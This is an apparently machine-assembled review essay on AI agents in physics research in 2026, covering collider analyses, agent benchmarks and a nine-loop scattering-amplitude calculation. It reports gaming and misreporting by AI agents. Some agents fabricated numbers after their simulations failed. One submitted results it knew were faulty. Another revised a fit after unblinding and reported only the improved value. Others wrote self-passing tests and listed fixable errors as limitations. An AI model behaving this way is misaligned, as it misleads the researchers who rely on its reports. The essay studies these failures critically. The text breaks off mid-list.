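With good tests, Bovy could leave the agent alone for longer. While he was away for two weeks, it merged 74 sets of changes into a separate copy of the code. GitHub's settings blocked it from altering the main versions or the test system. The list of expected test failures shrank from 392 to 140, short of the target of zero. The agent introduced some new errors but found and fixed them before he returned. Bovy credits the success to a clear, limited goal that the agent could check, and he doubts it could have made the broader design decisions alone.

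Some new programs have no complete reference to be checked against. In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude write about 12,000 lines of code to calculate how energy released in the early universe would distort the spectrum of the microwave background. No open program did the full calculation, but theory gives simple answers for very early and very late heating. Raising the radiation's energy by one part in 100,000 would produce a distortion called *μ* (unrelated to the cosine above) of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ if the heating happened early enough, or one called *y* of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ if it happened late. There is no simple formula for heating at times in between, but the group could use published tables from a program that is not openly available. For photons added directly to the radiation, they had only approximations and partial results in published plots.

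Claude also wrote the code's tests, more than 950 of them, and the code passed them all while it still contained physics errors. Baker and colleagues found formulas with the wrong dimensional factors and places where two large, nearly equal terms cancelled inaccurately. Without a reference program, the project lacked one of the best protections against circular self-verification.

Philcox used Claude for numerical and analytic work in about 50 sessions, with more than 8,000 prompts. He faced a similar gap, because his calculation added the next correction, at two loops, which CLASS-PT does not include. CLASS-PT could check the one-loop part, which uses the same machinery as the two-loop part. He checked the rest against large simulations of the universe. For one type of galaxy, the two-loop theory matched the simulations up to *k* = 0.34 *h* per megaparsec, compared with 0.20 for one loop.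 A good match alone would be weak evidence, because the theory has 49 adjustable coefficients. Philcox therefore also used the theory to estimate *σ*₈, which measures how strongly matter clusters, and recovered the value built into the simulations within the expected error.

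## Measurements from collider data

Nguyen's agent could compare its output with CLASS-PT at every step. Collider physicists have no program that gives the right answer to a measurement, so they test the method instead, mostly on simulated collisions whose true properties they know. In 2026, agents carried out whole measurements with archived collider data, first under close supervision and then almost alone. Most of these measurements repeated published ones, which makes them easy to judge but less informative about how an agent would handle something new.

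### From collisions to a result

A detector records each collision, or event, as a set of tracks and energy deposits. Analysts first select the events they want. Badea and colleagues, who measured thrust with data that ALEPH took in 1994, required at least five charged tracks and 15 GeV of charged energy, among other things, and kept 1,326,376 of 1,365,440 events. They calculated the thrust of each one as

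*T* = max Σ|**p**ᵢ · **n**| / Σ|**p**ᵢ|,

where **p**ᵢ is the momentum of particle *i* and **n** is the direction that makes *T* as large as possible. Two perfectly narrow jets flying apart give *T* = 1, and particles spread evenly in all directions give *T* = 1/2.

The analyst next uses a program called a generator to produce artificial collisions from theory, and a second program to simulate the detector. For each simulated event, the analyst knows both the true thrust and the thrust that the detector would have recorded. Badea and colleagues divided the thrust range from 0.58 to 1 into 42 bins, and the two values fell in the same bin for only about a third of the simulated events.

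Unfolding corrects for this blurring. Suppose two bins have true counts of 800 and 200, and a tenth of the events in each move to the other. The detector then records 740 and 260. Iterative Bayesian unfolding, the method used for thrust, starts from a guess, say 500 and 500. It calculates how many events in each recorded bin probably came from the other bin, moves them back, and uses the result as its next guess. Over five passes, the estimate for the first bin goes from 500 to 692, 757, 781, 792 and 796. Real data also contain random fluctuations, which extra passes amplify, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. Badea and colleagues stopped after five passes, and using four or six changed the result by less than 1% in 37 of the 42 bins.

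In a closure test, the analyst unfolds simulated data and checks that the result matches the known true distribution. The re-blurring test that Badea and colleagues gave their agent works similarly. Both tests can expose a fault in the unfolding, but neither is good at exposing an error in the detector simulation they rely on.

Systematic uncertainties cover errors that more data would not reduce. To estimate one, analysts usually change an assumption, repeat the analysis and see how much the result changes. For thrust, the agents doubled the minimum transverse momentum of a track, removed 2.5% of the neutral particles at random, and adjusted the simulation to match three modern generators. The choice of generator mattered most over the central part of the range.

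Blinding means hiding the result until the method is final. Analysts who can see the result tend to search for mistakes only until it looks right. To prevent this, analysts develop the method on simulated data, or on data that cannot contain the signal, and "unblind" the rest at the end.

### Thrust, with physicists in charge

Badea and colleagues wrote none of the analysis code by hand. Claude Code and Codex processed the data, ran the unfolding, calculated the uncertainties, made the figures and drafted most of the paper. The physicists gave the agents ALEPH's 2004 thrust paper, older analysis code and internal notes, and made the main analysis decisions themselves.

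Most of the faults the group describes are in the archived data and simulation. An excess of events at one angle around the beam came from a particular region of the detector. A bump in the track directions came from rounding when the archive was reprocessed, and some narrow peaks in the simulation remain unexplained. The group judged that the bump and the peaks had a negligible effect on thrust. It does not list the agents' mistakes, but it reports that physicists often had to spell out expectations they had taken for granted, and that figures needed many rounds of correction.

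The paper contains at least one mistake. It lists seven sources of uncertainty and says the total combines all seven, but the printed formula has only six terms. The formula omits the uncertainty from the limited number of simulated events, which is larger than the statistical uncertainty of the data in every bin. The omission may be only a misprint.

The final distribution agrees well with the 2004 result from *T* = 0.62 to 0.99, and differs most in the last bin, where the simulation is least reliable. This is good evidence that the agents carried out the standard steps correctly, but weaker evidence of an independent measurement, because they had the published result from the start. The good agreement also depended on a correction for photons that the electron or positron emits before the collision. The correction is legitimate, since both earlier ALEPH analyses made it, but its absence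 is much easier to notice with a published curve for comparison.

### Model reviewers and one human gate

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, removed most of the supervision. Their framework, Just Furnish Context (JFC), gives Claude Code a request, the data, and written guidance on how physicists carry out an analysis. For ALEPH data, the agent can also search a collection of papers from LEP, the collider where ALEPH operated. A coordinating agent hands the work to fresh agents in stages:

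1. Choose a strategy and explore the data.
2. Select events and estimate the backgrounds, which are ordinary processes that resemble the signal.
3. Run the full analysis on simulated data.
4. Repeat it on a random 10% of the real data.
5. Wait for a person to approve unblinding, ask for changes or stop the project.
6. Analyse all the data and write the report.

Model reviewers replace the colleagues who would normally criticise each stage. One is given only the request and the work, and judges them as an outside referee would. Another checks the work against the group's written rules and compares it with published analyses. Others suggest improvements or check citations and layout. A further reviewer runs programmed checks, for example that no efficiency exceeds 100%. An arbiter decides whether the work passes, but it cannot overrule that reviewer's most serious warnings. The same model,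 Claude Opus 4.8, plays every role, so the reviewers may miss the same errors as the analyst.

JFC completed five analyses of ALEPH data and one analysis of data from CMS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each took roughly ten hours on a subscription that cost about $200 a month.

Moreno and colleagues describe the requests as short, giving only the goal and the location of the data, but some of the requests they print contain much more. The one for the Higgs boson's decay to tau leptons, heavier relatives of the electron, asks for a particular category of events, explains how to estimate one background from data, and sets the uncertainty on another background at 10–15%. Badea and colleagues would have counted several of these instructions among the physicist's decisions. People therefore contributed to the Higgs analysis through the request, before the approval stage.

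### Eight agreements out of nine

The group compared nine of JFC's numbers with published values, and eight agreed within two standard deviations. The table shows six of the nine comparisons. The last column gives the ratio of JFC's uncertainty to the published one.

| Quantity | JFC | Published | Difference in standard deviations | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | −0.6 | 13 |
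| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 2.984 ± 0.008 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of the Z's quark decays that give *b* quarks | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

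Large uncertainties make it easier for JFC's results to agree with the published values. Its Z mass differs from the published value by eight times the published uncertainty, and it counts as agreeing only because JFC's own uncertainty is 13 times the published one. Seven of the nine results have uncertainties at least four times as large as the published ones. The width, the one result that disagrees with its published value, is among the other two.

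The width describes how quickly the collision rate falls as the energy moves away from the Z's mass. According to JFC's own report, the fitted peak was too narrow because the event selection kept a slightly different fraction of events at energies away from the peak, and the correction for this was imperfect. If all nine uncertainties were right, a discrepancy this large would turn up in at most about 0.6% of such sets of nine. Comparison with the published value shows that the result is off by 0.044 GeV, which a reader could not tell from the quoted uncertainty of 0.012 GeV.

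### A fit that changed after unblinding

The Higgs signal strength is the measured rate divided by the predicted rate, so its expected value is 1. JFC's first fit to the unblinded data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to the top-quark background. It had measured this background in a separate sample but had not used that measurement in the fit. Once it did, the fit gave 1.20 ± 1.13.

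The new method is better, but the agent adopted it after seeing the first result, and the result moved towards the expected value. Blinding is meant to prevent this. The agent's short paper on the measurement gives only the second result. Blinding was also weaker than it would be for a new quantity, because the request named two CMS papers that contain the published values.

A second problem was the agent's faulty test of how well the fit describes the data. It made every fit look nearly perfect, with a *p*-value of about 0.99. After the agent replaced it with the standard test, the *p*-value fell to 0.065, a narrow pass. The statistical model gives the same results in Combine, a separate program that CMS uses. This agreement makes a numerical error in the fit unlikely, but it does not rule out a wrong background estimate, because both programs start from the same inputs.

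Moreno and colleagues ran the same Higgs request once each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. All three results are compatible within their large uncertainties, but Fable's is negative. Since the agents had the same data, most of the spread must come from their analysis choices.

The model reviewers caught important mistakes. In one draft, the agent claimed that its data excluded the leading generators "at high significance". The reviewers traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties and made the agent withdraw it. Moreno and colleagues found that, more often, the agents diagnosed a problem correctly but listed it as a limitation instead of fixing it.

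### A measurement with no published value

That draft measured the Lund jet plane in collisions between electrons and positrons, the only one of the results that, as far as the group knows, nobody had obtained before. Experiments had already measured the plane in collisions between protons. A quark leaving a collision emits gluons, and the Lund jet plane maps these emissions by angle and sideways momentum. JFC found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 emissions in each half of an event.

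The agent checked the result with a different unfolding method, which changed the average by 0.19%, and with data from other years, which agreed to within 0.11%. In the closure test, the measure of mismatch was 2.44, though it should be about 1. The agent had set its alarm threshold at 3, so it continued and added an uncertainty of 0.4%. The mismatch is probably harmless, because the total uncertainty is 4.7%.

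The detector simulation is a bigger concern. Only one simulated sample includes the detector, so every variation of the unfolding relies on the same description of it. The measured average is within 1.4% of the prediction from the old generator behind that sample, but 9–18% above the predictions of four modern simulations. The old generator should come close because it was tuned to ALEPH data. Developers have also tuned modern generators to LEP data, however, so it is odd that all four predictions are so low. The excess may be real, or the data and the predictions may count slightly different sets of particles, which a specialist would want to rule out first. Moreno and colleagues offer the result as a candidate for others to verify, and write that experts must check any such analysis before it counts as science.

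### Reproducing searches for new particles

A single run of each analysis cannot show how often an agent is correct. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran six agents three times each on ten tasks in *Collider-Bench*, where agents must reproduce published numbers, as in PRBench. The researchers kept the reference values out of the agents' workspaces.

The tasks come from four CMS searches for supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. The agent receives the paper and a description of one hypothetical particle. It has to simulate collisions that produce the particle, apply the paper's event selection, and predict how many events CMS should have seen in each bin. The papers leave out details, and the public detector simulation only approximates the one that CMS uses internally. The error is

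*d* = √[Σ(*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² / Σ*y*ₖ²],

where *ŷ*ₖ is the agent's prediction for bin *k* and *y*ₖ is the reference value. A perfect answer gives 0, and predicting zero events everywhere gives 1. To pass, an agent needs an error below 0.33, which was the worst result on any task when a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7.

The medians in the table are taken over the ten tasks, using each agent's average error per task. The shape error compares only how the events are distributed, not their total number.

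| Agent | Tasks with average error below 0.33 | Median error | Median shape error | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3 | 0.46 | 0.16 | $10.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2 | 0.51 | 0.15 | $14.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1 | 0.76 | 0.40 | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 | $3.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode | 0 | 0.99 | 0.42 | $0.89 |

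The sixth agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was sometimes wrong by a factor of hundreds. These scores date from May 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what agents could do by the end of that year.

The gap between the two error columns suggests that the most common failure was scaling the whole histogram by the wrong factor. The expected number of events is the size of the dataset multiplied by the rate at which collisions produce the particle, the probability that it decays in the required way, and the fraction of events that survive the selection. With CMS's dataset of 35.9 inverse femtobarns, a rate of 10 femtobarns, a decay probability of one half and a surviving fraction of 10%, about 18 events are expected. An agent that looks up the rate for the wrong mass gets every bin wrong by the same factor, but its histogram still has the right shape. Several agents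 made mistakes of this kind.

A model that judged 364 runs classed 6% of them as fabricated, and most of those were Haiku's. Some agents had typed in made-up numbers after their simulations failed. The strongest models did not do this, but in one run Opus found that its simulation treated an invisible particle as visible, started a corrected version, but submitted the faulty numbers because the new ones were not ready. Opus and GPT-5.5 used about 40 minutes or less of the two and a half hours allowed, so time was not usually the problem.

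The same Opus model stayed within 0.33 on all ten tasks when a physicist guided it, but averaged below 0.33 on only two when it worked alone. However, the supervised agent compared its final numbers with the reference values, and the physicist helped interpret any discrepancy. The autonomous agents had no such feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the reference values, which a supervisor could not provide for a new measurement.

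Better tools might remove some of the errors without a supervisor's help. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) propose that agents call tested programs for established calculations instead of writing new code each time. Each program would carry a machine-readable statement of its conventions and when it is valid. Checking against this statement might reveal a production rate for the wrong process, but the agent would still have to work out which process the paper refers to. Menzo and colleagues still want a person to check how the agent combines the programs.

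### Checking a result that nobody has published

Repeating a known measurement shows that an agent can select events, unfold a distribution and fit a model, skills that a new measurement also needs. But the usefulness of a new measurement depends on its quoted uncertainty, and nine comparisons, most with very wide uncertainties, are too few to show whether an agent's uncertainties can be trusted. The one clear failure was detected because a published value was available for comparison.

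Physicists can still test some new results by changing one thing at a time. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity used to test for quantum entanglement between two Z bosons in simulated events from a proposed Chinese collider. They told the agent not to use the published values, though nothing prevented it from looking them up. It reproduced all four to within about 2%. They then asked the agent whether the detector distorts the quantity and why, without having an answer to give it.

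The agent traced the largest distortion to a rule that discards muons with too much other energy nearby. Muons close to a jet fail this rule more often, which skews the angles used to calculate the quantity. To test this explanation, the agent loosened or bypassed the rule and looked at what changed. The physicists approved the definitions beforehand and interpreted the results. The check was persuasive partly because the events were simulated, so the group could compare the reconstructed angles with the true ones.

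*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) extends this idea to whole analyses. Its organisers use CMS's full detector simulation to build "sealed worlds", each with a hidden signal of known size. Over many such worlds, a reliable agent's 68% confidence ranges should contain the true size about 68% of the time. Overconfident ranges would contain it less often, and ranges as wide as most of JFC's might contain it more often. This tests readiness for new measurements much better than repeating old ones does, but it cannot cover faults that the simulation leaves out, such as the excess at one angle that Badea and colleagues found by inspecting the real data.

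## Two results on particle scattering formulas

Scattering amplitudes are easier to check than new collider measurements. A correct amplitude must satisfy many exact mathematical conditions at once, while checking a measurement requires a detector simulation that may itself be wrong. Language models produced two notable amplitude results in 2026. In February, OpenAI models guessed and proved a formula for the scattering of gluons. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had extended a famous calculation one step further than humans had, after one prompt and almost no further guidance. The September result is probably the best evidence that agents can sometimes work without constant supervision.

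### Amplitudes, loops and a simplified theory

A scattering amplitude is a complex number assigned to a collision with given incoming and outgoing particles. Its squared magnitude determines how likely the incoming particles are to turn into the outgoing ones. The amplitude depends on the particles' momenta, so theorists look for a formula that works for any values of the momenta.

They usually calculate it as a series of corrections. The first term comes from "tree" diagrams, which have no closed paths. Each further term adds a loop, a closed path along which unobserved particles travel. The momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles do not determine the momentum in a loop, so theorists have to integrate over all possible values. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and even the most precise predictions in particle physics use only five, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题*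 (2026), a Chinese article on Claude's result.

To go further, theorists work with a simplified model called planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory. Like the real theory of the strong force, it contains gluons, but it also has other particles related to them by four supersymmetries. "Planar" means that the number of colours, the strong-force version of electric charge, is so large that only diagrams without crossing lines matter. The theory doesn't describe our world, but its symmetries make the answers much simpler, and methods developed for it may carry over to real collisions. 韩扬眉 (2026) writes in *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, a report for *China Science Daily*, that physicists call it the hydrogen atom of the twenty-first century.

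The simplest nontrivial amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory describes six gluons in the "maximally helicity-violating" (MHV) configuration (Dixon and Li, 2026, *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*). A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on whether it spins along or against its direction of motion. In an MHV amplitude, two gluons have one helicity and the rest have the other. Lance Dixon, of the SLAC laboratory and Stanford, and his collaborators extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, according to 张 (2026, *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*).

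### The challenge and the prompt

Matt von Hippel helped to calculate the six-particle amplitude at five, six and seven loops before he became a science writer. In August 2026 he wrote on his blog that AI would start to worry him when it solved one of the big problems in his old field on an ordinary academic's computing budget (*It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, 4gravitons, 2026). His examples included calculating the same amplitude at nine loops and determining whether the theory N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops.

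The idea came from Anastasia Volovich, according to 4gravitons. At a conference in Dixon's honour in June, she proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover" of the field. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he liked it because it was computationally hard. He writes that nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until somebody finds it, but he thought he could judge the difficulty of a computation.

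At the end of August, two physicists employed by Anthropic told him that they had done it using Claude Science, a harness for scientists, with the model Claude Fable 5.1. According to 新智元, the researcher simply asked Claude for the six-particle amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory at nine loops. He then told Claude that he was going to bed, that it should continue unless he stopped it, and that he wanted a progress report every four to six hours. Claude worked for several days.

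### How the bootstrap works

Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and others had developed to avoid the loop integrals. The theorist writes the unknown amplitude as

*A* = *c*₁*F*₁ + *c*₂*F*₂ + *c*₃*F*₃ + …,

where the *F*s are all the functions that could appear and the *c*s are unknown fractions. Physical conditions then rule out most combinations, much as the rules of sudoku rule out most ways of filling the grid. Each condition gives linear equations for the *c*s, so the problem becomes one of linear algebra.

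The functions are polylogarithms, which generalise the logarithm. Theorists summarise each one with its "symbol", a sum of words whose letters stand for simple expressions in the momenta. For example, the symbol of ln *x* ln *y* is *xy* + *yx*. At nine loops the words have 18 letters. The alphabet for six particles has nine letters, so there are 9¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, possible words.

A toy version shows how the conditions work. The letters *x* and *y* form four two-letter words: *xx*, *xy*, *yx* and *yy*. If the answer must stay the same when *x* and *y* are swapped, then *xx* and *yy* have the same coefficient, as do *xy* and *yx*, which leaves two unknowns. If another rule forbids *x* next to *y*, only one unknown remains, and one known value determines it.

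*Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) lists the conditions for real amplitudes, which include these:

- First-entry conditions allow only a few letters at the start of a word, because the amplitude can become singular only in certain places.
- Steinmann relations, and related rules, limit which letters can follow one another.
- In a collinear limit, two of the six particles move in the same direction, and the amplitude must reduce to a known one for five particles.
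- Symmetry requires the amplitude to respond in a definite way to a relabelling of the particles or a mirror reflection.

*The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) points out that some of the inputs are educated guesses. For instance, theorists may not have proved that the list of candidate functions is complete.

When there are more conditions than unknowns, a mistake usually leaves no solution. In the toy example, if a sign error gave *xx* and *yy* opposite coefficients while known values required both to be 1, the equations would contradict each other. 新智元 reports that Dixon compares the real calculation to a house of cards, which one bug or wrong sign can bring down. In Schwartz's C-parameter project, by contrast, Claude could hide its errors by adjusting a curve until it looked right.

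### Two routes to nine loops

Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways. In the direct method, it listed the candidate functions for six particles and eliminated those that broke the conditions. It wrote the programs in Python, and running them took the equivalent of a week on 96 processors and cost about $100.

The indirect method begins with a simpler quantity, a three-particle form factor, which describes how a source outside the theory produces three particles. Antipodal duality relates this form factor to the six-particle amplitude. Roughly, reversing every word in the form factor's symbol and replacing the letters according to a fixed rule gives the amplitude's symbol on a slice of the possible momenta. Dixon's group had used this duality to reach eight loops.

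At nine loops, the group's earlier procedure would have had 1.85 million unknowns, more than the computer's memory could handle. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer and then applied the symmetries, which reduced the number to 76,000. To avoid rounding errors, it solved the equations in whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. It could repeat the calculation with other primes as a check. Only one solution satisfied all the conditions. The amplitude has more than 30 billion terms on one slice alone, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

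张 reports that the two methods agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, which presumably belong to a more compact form than the one with 30 billion terms. Unrelated mistakes would almost never produce the same 100,000 numbers. Only the indirect method depends on the duality, so the agreement also tests it.

The two methods are not completely independent, because the same model wrote both sets of programs and took the conditions from the same group's papers. The same misunderstanding could therefore affect both. In the C-parameter project, for example, Claude, GPT and Gemini all mishandled the same constant. In the nine-loop calculation, however, a result with a shared error would also have had to satisfy all the other conditions, which is much less likely.

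Each method cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Von Hippel notes in *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) that at least 90% of the computing cost went to running the language model. He finds it crazy to use about ten times as much computing as a human programmer would have needed, but he has applied for grants whose yearly travel budgets were larger than the cost of each method.

### Dixon's check and Anthropic's account

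Dixon received the result on 1 September and confirmed that it was correct after two weeks of checking. His group was unusually well prepared because it had been training its own small models to predict higher loops and already had tools to test any candidate answer. Claude had also delivered its result in the group's usual file format. Dixon said that while he was checking Claude's work, Claude was also checking all of his group's earlier work.

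The account of how Claude reached the answer has much less support than the answer itself. Von Hippel has not seen the logs. He writes in 4gravitons that he believes Anthropic anyway, because the staff could look up details as soon as he asked for them and the result fits what he would expect of Claude Science. He adds that other scientists can use the same model, so they would soon discover any exaggeration. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September, after the physicists first told him of their success.

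Anthropic also paid von Hippel to write about the result on its science blog. He says he asked for a fee because he is a freelancer, the fee was about average for his journalism, and he signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement. The company could suggest only light edits, and he says he didn't change his message. These ties do not weaken Dixon's check of the formula, but the evidence that people hardly intervened comes from the company that sells the model. A physicist judging how much supervision such work needs would also want to know how many similar runs had failed.

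### A second group, with less help from AI

On 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Song He and two students at the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted the symbols of six-particle amplitudes from two to nine loops. They covered both the MHV amplitude and a harder type called NMHV. Unlike Claude, they did not find the complete functions. A symbol leaves out some constants. For example, ln² *x* and ln² *x* + π² have the same symbol.

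The students, Xiang Li and Jirong Jing, had helped develop a new version of the bootstrap. The group used symmetries from the start to split the problem into smaller parts, whereas theorists often apply them at the end to filter or check the candidates. This saved enough memory for one workstation to build the huge list of candidates. GPT-6 worked out some of the constraints and helped automate parts of the procedure. The nine-loop calculation then ran in less than half a day. After further improvements, the group completed ten loops for both amplitudes within a day. 韩扬眉 reports that the corresponding form factor has 538,819,472,142 terms.

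| | Anthropic's run | Song He's group |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Complete function for the MHV amplitude at nine loops | Symbols of the MHV and NMHV amplitudes, first to nine loops and then to ten |
| Method | Published methods, which Claude adapted | A new version of the bootstrap, devised by the group |
| Work done by AI | All the programming and calculation | Some constraints and some automation |
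| Running time | Several days | Less than half a day for nine loops, once the programs were ready |

The running times are not directly comparable, because a symbol contains less information than a function and He stresses that the half-day excludes much earlier theory and programming. Even so, the group went one loop further than Claude, largely because people had devised a better method. Both groups put their files on the public archive Zenodo, so anyone can compare the nine-loop MHV symbols. That would be a more independent check than the agreement between Claude's two methods, because different people and a different model produced the second result.

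Both results also overtook Dixon's group, which had been working on nine loops since 2023. Dixon joked that first a machine and then a team of humans and a machine had beaten him to it. Von Hippel had assumed that a company would talk to a specialist before attempting one of his problems, and he felt blindsided when Anthropic contacted Dixon only afterwards. He has asked the company to approach the scientists first if it tries any of his other problems.

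### A formula for any number of gluons

In the February project, the difficulty came from the number of gluons rather than loops. A tree amplitude for *n* gluons naively has about *n*! terms, which is 720 for six gluons and more than three million for ten. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found that these reduce to a single term for MHV amplitudes. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, studied amplitudes in which only one gluon has minus helicity. Physicists had often presumed that these were zero.

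Theorists usually show that the amplitude is zero by counting vectors. Each gluon has a polarization vector, and every term in the amplitude multiplies these vectors by one another or by momenta. A theorist can normally choose the polarization vectors so that all their products with one another are zero. A nonzero term would then have to pair each of the *n* polarization vectors with a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

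The loophole is that this choice involves dividing by a quantity that can be zero. For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, this happens only when the gluons move exactly parallel. But theorists also use complex momenta, or "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space. There the gluons can be parallel in one mathematical sense without being parallel in another, and the amplitude need not vanish. The result therefore concerns the structure of the theory and does not predict a new kind of collider event. Guevara and colleagues write that they don't yet understand what role these amplitudes play.

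They give explicit formulas for three to six gluons, which have 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms. When one gluon comes in and all the others go out, the formulas become much shorter. The one for four gluons is

*A*₄ = ½(*s*₁₂ + *s*₂₃) × ½(*s*₃₄ + *s*₄₁).

Each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on how the momenta of two gluons are arranged. For example, if *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ are +1 and the other two are −1, the amplitude is 1 × (−1) = −1.

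The paper presents these small cases as the authors' work and does not say whether a model helped to shorten them. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to guess the general formula:

*A*ₙ = ½(*s*₂,₃ + *s*₁,₂) × ½(*s*₃,₄ + *s*₁,₂₃) × … × ½(*s*ₙ₋₁,ₙ + *s*₁,₂…ₙ₋₁).

Here *s*₁,₂₃ compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 and 3, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Every factor is 1, −1 or 0, so the amplitude is too.

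An internal OpenAI model then proved that the formula, which was based on a pattern in four cases, holds for every *n*. The proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. For six gluons, the recursion adds up the contributions from the 16 ways of dividing five of them into consecutive groups. In this special region, any group of two or more gluons contributes zero, so only the division into single gluons remains. A few lines of algebra turn its contribution into the formula.

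The authors checked the formula by hand with the recursion and tested it against several identities that any such amplitude must obey. One of these is Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires that as a gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude becomes the amplitude for the other gluons multiplied by a known factor. For the last gluon, this can be seen directly from the formula, because the final bracket, with its ½, is that factor and the rest is the formula for *n* − 1 gluons.

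This was much easier to check than the nine-loop result, because a specialist can follow a proof of a few pages line by line but can't read 30 billion terms. Readers can learn less about supervision from this project, because the paper doesn't report how many prompts or failed attempts came before the guess or the proof. The paper discloses ties to OpenAI. Lupsasca lists the company as one of his affiliations, Kevin Weil signs on its behalf, and Andrew Strominger thanks it for hosting him while the group finished the project. A follow-up in March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

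Agents can also propose algorithms that make amplitude calculations for particle collisions more efficient, according to *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) in *Physics World*. In principle, this kind of search needs little supervision, because a program can time each new algorithm and check its output against the old one's.

### Why one prompt was enough

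According to Dixon's check, Claude did not go wrong during several days without supervision, which suggests that a physicist does not always have to inspect each step. Von Hippel thinks the best agents can now follow a complicated recipe consistently, but could not have followed this one six months earlier. Schwartz's attempt to get a whole paper from a single prompt had failed about eight months earlier. Part of the case for constant supervision is therefore based on models that are already out of date.

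But better models cannot be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 failed most of its attempts at the FrontierPhysics projects. The harness and the time limit were different there, but the type of problem probably mattered more.

People had supplied a great deal before the nine-loop run began. Volovich and von Hippel had chosen a question that specialists cared about and that seemed just out of reach. The question had one definite answer, like the short problems in TheoPhysEval, which the best agents nearly always solve. Von Hippel described the method as "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". Years of work had also produced the consistency conditions and the lower-loop answers, against which an agent could test its programs.

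Besides following the recipe, Claude wrote all the code and found a way to reduce the number of unknowns from 1.85 million to 76,000. The indirect method would not have fitted in memory without this reduction. But Claude did not have to decide what to calculate or what would count as a correct answer. Dixon considers a model's ability to organise and carry out such a calculation a great success, and he thinks it would be a different matter if models began to propose new physical principles before people did.

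After von Hippel's post appeared, readers without this preparation began sending him discoveries they had made with AI and considered even more impressive. He replied with *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (4gravitons, 2026).

A physicist can therefore leave an agent alone for longer when a wrong final answer would be easy to recognise. In the nine-loop calculation, almost any mistake would have broken a condition or made the two methods disagree, so inspecting the work every few hours would have added little. The C-parameter calculation had fewer such conditions, and a collider measurement has fewer still, so errors in the middle of the work are more likely to go unnoticed. Even for the nine-loop calculation, Anthropic needed one of the few people in the world who could check the result, and his check took longer than the calculation.

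## Tests of criticism by a second model and of built-in checks

Dixon spent two weeks checking Claude's nine-loop amplitude, but few results get a review like that. Physicists often ask a second model to criticise an agent's work instead, as Schwartz did with GPT and Gemini, or build checks into the harness. There is little evidence on how many errors either method prevents, though both seem sensible.

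### An Actor, a Critic and a Judge

Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, tested critique with a system called SCALAR. One model, the Actor, attempts a problem. Another, the Critic, comments on the attempt, and the Actor tries again. A third, the Judge, marks every attempt against a known solution. A run ends when an attempt passes, when the marks stop improving, or after four or five attempts.

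The three problems come from graduate textbooks:

- Propagator: evaluate a function that describes how a quantum field at one point is correlated with the field at another, when the points are too far apart for light to connect them. This takes careful algebra but little physical insight.
- Lifetime: find how long a heavy particle lives on average before it decays into two identical lighter ones. The calculation is short, but the solver has to understand decay rates.
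- String theory: find the "weights" of five quantities, which describe how each responds to rescaling and rotation, and then repeat the exercise in a modified theory.

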